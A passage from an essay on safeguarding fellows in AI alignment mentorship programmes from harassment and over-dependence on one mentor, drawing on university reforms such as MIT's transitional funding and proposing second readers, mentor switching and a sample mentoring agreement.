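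Other fellows in the mentor's stream need to know who supervises them now, but not why. His employer, his funders and other programmes need to know more if they have a decision to make about him. The programme should send them a short statement of what it found, how it reached the finding, what sanction it imposed and when the sanction ends. The mentor should see the statement first and be able to attach a reply. EV showed Cotton-Barratt a draft of its public findings and made a few small changes after he responded.

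Careful wording also reduces the risk of a defamation claim. A director who writes "we found that he sent sexual messages to a fellow after she asked him to stop" is much safer than one who tells a friend at a party that the man is a predator. In England, the person who made a damaging statement normally has to prove that it was substantially true, whereas in Massachusetts Sabatini had to prove that Knouse's statements were false. English law protects some honest warnings to people with a legitimate interest in them, unless the speaker acted out of malice. Since 2024, California has protected people who describe their own experience of harassment without malice, and someone who successfully uses this defence can recover legal fees.

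### Informal bans and silent departures

Informal warnings can turn a limited sanction into a permanent one. Suppose one of five programmes excludes a mentor for a year. The directors of the other four hear that he has been "banned" and never invite him again. He is now shut out of the whole field indefinitely, and because nobody actually made that decision, he has no one to appeal to.

Rumours can put someone's funding at risk even without a finding of misconduct. In one of Wise's cases, a grantmaking body had heard vague reports of misconduct by someone in its field. She traced the concern to its source and found it was less serious than the reports had suggested. With permission, she told the grantmakers what had happened. If no one had checked, the person might have lost a grant without ever learning about the rumour.

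Saying nothing, on the other hand, risks passing the harasser on to another programme. EV published its findings partly because its projects were about to become independent organisations, which would set their own policies without access to all the facts.

Programmes can resolve most of this conflict by sharing findings but not rumours. If an investigation has upheld a serious complaint, the programme should tell any organisation that is about to give the mentor power over junior people. It should also say when its own sanction ends, so that the organisation can consider using the same end date when it makes its own decision. If the mentor leaves before the investigation is over, the programme should finish it if it can, and otherwise tell anyone who asks for a reference that a complaint remains unresolved. If the investigation clears the mentor, the programme should be willing to say so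 to anyone who has heard the rumour.

This compromise can still harm future mentees and innocent mentors. A guilty mentor whose only victim refuses to be identified may move to another programme with a clean record. An innocent mentor may lose a position because a cautious director prefers someone with no unresolved complaints. Faster investigations would help innocent mentors, and better protection from retaliation might persuade more victims to let an investigation go ahead.

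## How can a programme make mentees less dependent on one mentor?

A programme can pay its fellows directly, give each of them a second researcher who knows their work, and let them change mentors without giving a reason. These changes take decisions away from the mentor or give the fellow someone else to go to for help. They do much less about the opinions that people in a small field share privately. Universities have tried similar schemes for longer than alignment programmes have, but have published few results.

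### The argument for spreading power

In 2018 the National Academies recommended that universities consider spreading power over a trainee among several people, for example through networks of mentors, advice from a committee, and funding from the department instead of only from the supervisor. They also suggested that universities guarantee trainees' funding when a supervisor loses a grant over sexual harassment.

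In *Preventing Sexual Harassment and Reducing Harm by Addressing Abuses of Power*, Kleinman and Thomas (2023) explain, much as Emerson would, that a student who can get money, advice or a reference elsewhere depends less on the supervisor.

The evidence for this is indirect. The link between harassment and large differences in power is only a correlation. The National Academies also found that harassment does more damage when the harasser has more power over the target, so spreading power might reduce the harm even if it didn't prevent any incidents. Neither finding comes from testing a reform, and universities were still evaluating several of the schemes in Kleinman and Thomas's paper when it appeared.

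Adding supervisors could also backfire. A student with three supervisors has three people who could mistreat them, and if one does, the other two may side with that supervisor. Kleinman and Thomas describe *moral licensing*, in which people excuse bad behaviour by someone who seems responsible, such as a formally assigned mentor. A second supervisor is therefore most useful if they don't work for the first or otherwise depend on them.

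### What universities have tried

Most PhD students eventually get a thesis committee, but it may start late and meet rarely. Caltech's *Guidelines for Graduate Student Advising* call for a committee of at least three professors, which typically meets once a year, beginning after candidacy or in the fourth year. A first-year student with a bullying supervisor would have no committee to turn to. Under the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *Procedures for Dispute Resolution*, the committee makes the final decision when a student and mentor can't settle a scientific disagreement. The student or the mentor may also change the mentoring team if other attempts to resolve a dispute fail.

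One department at Vanderbilt University gives students a committee on arrival if they join a particular adviser's laboratory directly instead of trying several first. The department found that these direct entrants were more likely than other students to leave without a PhD or to have serious academic problems. About 40% of them were foreign nationals, who would have to leave the country if they left graduate school. Direct entrants now see the adviser's written "mentoring compact" before admission, and the department offers 12 weeks of funding to help them change advisers. Alignment fellows who go straight into one mentor's stream are in a similar position. But the direct entrants may have struggled for reasons other than dependence, and Kleinman and Thomas give no results for the reform.

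Co-supervision gives a student more regular contact with a second person than a yearly committee meeting does. Virginia Tech's *Summer 2024 Climate Committee Interim Report* (2024) lists secondary advisers among its preventive measures. Secondary advisers can also help when there is no misconduct. *Academic Mentorship Needs a More Scientific Approach*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that no one person can provide all the guidance and support a mentee needs.

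The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) went further and guaranteed money to students who leave a bad supervisor. One student who spoke to its working group had needed this kind of help. His supervisor dismissed him without warning 13 months into his studies, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *MIT Offers Financial Lifeline to Graduate Students Seeking Escape From Toxic Advisers*. His grant lasted until the end of the semester, but he needed another five months to finish his master's degree. The supervisor's department told him he wasn't its responsibility. An administrative assistant in another department eventually found a professor who hired him as a teaching assistant.

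Since spring 2021, MIT has guaranteed such students one semester of funding that doesn't depend on the supervisor. Barnhart, Chandrakasan and colleagues (2022), in *Phase I Proposal*, wanted the money to arrive within two weeks, so that nobody would miss a pay period. MIT's *Guaranteed Transitional Support* sets out the current terms:

- A coordinator asks about the situation, but the student needs no proof.
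- Students who don't trust their department can go to a coordinator outside it.
- The old supervisor can ask for a handover, usually of no more than 15 hours a week for four weeks.
- Coordinators help the student find other referees and check for retaliation during and after the move.

MIT stresses that a switch doesn't mean anyone was at fault. But it guarantees funding only to students who raise concerns about behaviour such as harassment or aggression, so they still have to speak against their supervisor to be sure of the money. The process can also be intimidating. Under MIT's *ChemE Transitional Funding Statement* (2021), a chemical engineering student's request could lead to a joint meeting with the adviser. MIT's current terms let a coordinator lead the conversation with the adviser if the relationship is too strained.

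MIT's *Guaranteed Transitional Support Program* (2023) reports that every department had appointed a coordinator and that feedback was overwhelmingly positive. About half of the moves to a new adviser involved financial support, but all the students needed coaching on how to switch. MIT gave percentages without the number of students, so it is unclear how many people the scheme helped. MIT also kept no detailed records of earlier switches, so the results can't be compared with previous years. The review recommended an annual count for each department.

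Other universities set more conditions. UCLA's *Transitional Position Program for Graduate Student Employees* (2025) had a single August deadline and chose among applicants partly by need. Students had to have worked for their supervisor for at least three quarters, explain their financial hardship, and get a memo from a senior member of their department confirming satisfactory progress. A student might fail the progress requirement because the supervisor they wanted to leave had held up their research. UC Davis' *Lab Transition Funding Options* describes one graduate programme's fund, for which the programme's chair and a graduate adviser review each request. UC San Diego's *PhD Student Guaranteed Transitional Support* offers engineering students a guarantee closer to MIT's. According to the University of Michigan's *Transitional Support for Change of Advisors*, the university asked all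 its doctoral programmes to publish a procedure for changing advisers by early 2025.

### Adapting these ideas to twelve weeks

A fellowship would have to shorten most of these schemes. Vanderbilt's transition funding lasts as long as a MATS fellowship, and a four-week handover would take up a third of one.

The simplest step is for the programme to control the stipend, housing and computing budget. MATS already provides all three, including $12,000 for computing in summer 2026 (MATS, 2026). A programme should also tell fellows in writing that a mentor can't cancel this support.

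Each fellow also needs a second researcher, or "second reader", who could write him a reference. A research manager can describe how the fellow works but may not be able to judge a technical result. The second reader could come from another stream, read the fellow's research plan and draft results, and discuss each with him for an hour. The second reader shouldn't report to the mentor or be applying to her for a job or a grant.

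About 75% of MATS fellows continue into the extension, which accounts for roughly 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme. In an older version of its FAQ, MATS wrote that its executive would "usually defer" to the mentor's judgement. It now also has reviewers assess the fellow's project milestones double-blind. But MATS says a fellow still needs his mentor's endorsement, so she may be able to stop him from continuing even if the reviewers like his work. A panel could instead treat her opinion as evidence. She would put it in writing, he could reply, and the second reader could endorse him if she refused.

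A fellow should also be able to change mentors without giving a reason. MATS's FAQ offers feedback forms that go to all staff, the two directors or the board, but describes no procedure for changing mentors. A programme could promise to find a new mentor within a week, have the research manager tell the previous mentor, and limit the handover to two days. After about week eight, having the second reader supervise the rest of the project may make more sense.

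A programme could offer extra paid weeks to fellows who switch mentors late. If six of 120 fellows switched and each got four more weeks at MATS's winter 2027 rate of $1,600 a week, the extra stipends would cost $38,400, or less than 2% of the cohort's $2.3 million in stipends. Housing and office space would add to that cost.

A harasser's fellows could leave one after another without the programme learning why, so it should count departures from each mentor and invite fellows to explain in confidence, even months later. The count alone is weak evidence of misconduct. If 5% of fellows switch for innocent reasons, a mentor who has supervised eight people has about a 6% chance of losing at least two of them, so about six in 100 such mentors would look suspicious by chance. Two departures are a good reason to talk to former fellows, but not to punish the mentor.

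Authorship is easier to discuss before there are results to dispute. The mentor and fellow can write down who expects to be an author, what the first author will do, and when they will review the list. Participants in Boston University's compulsory research training draw up authorship guidelines together, according to Kleinman and Thomas. Projects change, so the first list can't be final, but the mentor shouldn't be able to change it alone.

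A mentor should step out of grant and hiring decisions about people she has recently supervised, as she would for a partner or close friend. She could still write a reference that all the decision-makers read. A fellowship can't impose this rule on a funder or an AI company, but it can ask mentors to declare their outside roles and agree to the rule before they take on fellows.

### Recounting the ten decisions

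In the earlier example, a fellow faced ten career decisions in a year, and his mentor could affect nine of them. Each row of the table adds one change to those in the rows above it.

| Change | What moves | Decides | Influences | Opinion if asked | No part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Programme controls stipend, housing and computing | Computing budget | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
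| Second reader | Nothing | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Panel decides extension | Extension | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Change of mentor without reasons | Project | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Written authorship agreement | Order of authors | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Recusal | Grant | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

After all six changes, the only decision the mentor makes herself is admission, and at that point the mentee can still apply to other mentors. But she can affect seven of the ten decisions, down from nine. Besides admission, she still influences his project, the order of authors and the workshop invitation, and people may ask her about the extension, the shared office and his first job.

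The count of ten decisions leaves out two of the most useful protections, stipend and housing, because the programme in the example already provided them. If the mentor had controlled both, she would have started with five decisions out of twelve.

The second reader doesn't move any decision either, but he gives the fellow another source of evidence about his work. In the earlier calculation, the fellow's chance of at least one job offer fell from 89% to 76% if his mentor halved his chances at the seven employers she could reach. If a second reference undid half the damage, raising his chance at each of the seven from 10% to 15%, his overall chance would recover to 84%. For a specialist with only four possible employers, all within the mentor's reach, it would rise from 34% to 48%.

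The second reader and the right to change mentors probably matter most, and they work best together. A fellow who is free to change mentors may still stay if nobody else can vouch for him, and even with a second referee, a fellow who can't change has to put up with the mentor until the programme ends. The written authorship agreement is also worth having because it takes almost no effort. Recusal matters a lot, but only to the few fellows whose mentor sits on the relevant committee.

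None of these changes stops a hiring manager from phoning the mentor, who can still reach seven of the ten employers. A programme can ask mentors to give references only in writing, but it can't monitor what they say in informal conversations.

### What it costs

Places are scarce because mentors have little spare time. If the second reader spends four hours on each fellow, a cohort of 120 needs 480 hours, or about five hours from each of 100 mentors over the programme. Some mentors might refuse, so a programme could also use alumni or researchers who can't commit to a full mentorship. A reference based on four hours will be less detailed than one based on weekly meetings, but an employer can still learn from it whether the fellow understands his own results.

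A panel may also know the work less well than the mentor. She has seen the fellow recover from failed experiments, while the reviewers see only a plan and a poster. That is a good reason to ask for her written opinion, but not to give her a veto. Even under double-blind review, a reviewer in a small field may recognise a project from its subject. No study compares panels' decisions on fellowship extensions with mentors' decisions, so a programme that tries a panel should check later how the accepted fellows did.

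Recusing a mentor can remove the person who best understands an application, and in a narrow specialism the remaining assessors may make a worse decision. If she can submit evidence but not vote, they still get most of what she knows. Removing her vote also helps applicants who don't have a former mentor among the assessors. In hiring, a strict recusal rule could hurt fellows, because some mentors take them on partly in the hope of recruiting them. It would be enough for someone else at the company to make the final decision.

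Small programmes may have nobody to run all this. LASR Labs had six supervisors for its winter 2026 round, so each could act as second reader for another team without new staff. Programmes that share a building could share a coordinator to handle changes of mentor. A remote programme with volunteer mentors may not be able to promise a replacement, but it can supply a standard agreement, let a mentee leave without penalty, and confirm in writing what work they completed.

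### The first week

A mentor can start by telling the fellow which employers, funders and programmes she advises, since he may not know how wide her influence is. She can introduce him to at least two other researchers and explain what she would need to see before writing him a strong reference. She should also tell him that he can disagree with her, and then ask him to criticise a specific part of the project, because a general invitation is easy to ignore.

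The fellow can book his first meeting with the second reader and find out how to change mentors before he has any reason to. He should keep a dated record of his experiments and ideas to help settle any question about credit. It is also sensible to save the complaints contacts outside the programme's accounts, in case he needs them after he leaves.

The two should then complete a short agreement. A fellow may find bad terms as hard to refuse as any other request from his mentor, so the programme should write the default text and have the research manager approve any changes. In this sample, Priya is the mentor, Sam is the fellow, and all the details are invented.

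1. Meetings: Priya and Sam meet for an hour every Tuesday at 10. Whoever cancels offers another time that week. Sam doesn't have to answer messages in the evening or at weekends.
2. Credit: Sam will be first author if he runs the main experiments and writes the first draft. Priya and Sam will review the list of authors in week six and before submission. If they disagree, Elena, the second reader, will hear both of them and suggest a solution. Sam keeps credit for his work if he changes mentors.
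3. Feedback: Priya gives Sam written comments on his work every two weeks. In week five she tells him whether she would support an extension and what is missing. Sam tells her which parts of her supervision aren't helping.
4. If something goes wrong: Sam can speak to Joan, his research manager, or to Amir, who works for a different organisation. He doesn't have to raise the problem with Priya first, and he can ask Joan for another mentor without giving a reason. Nothing in this agreement stops either of them from making a complaint or asking anyone for advice.
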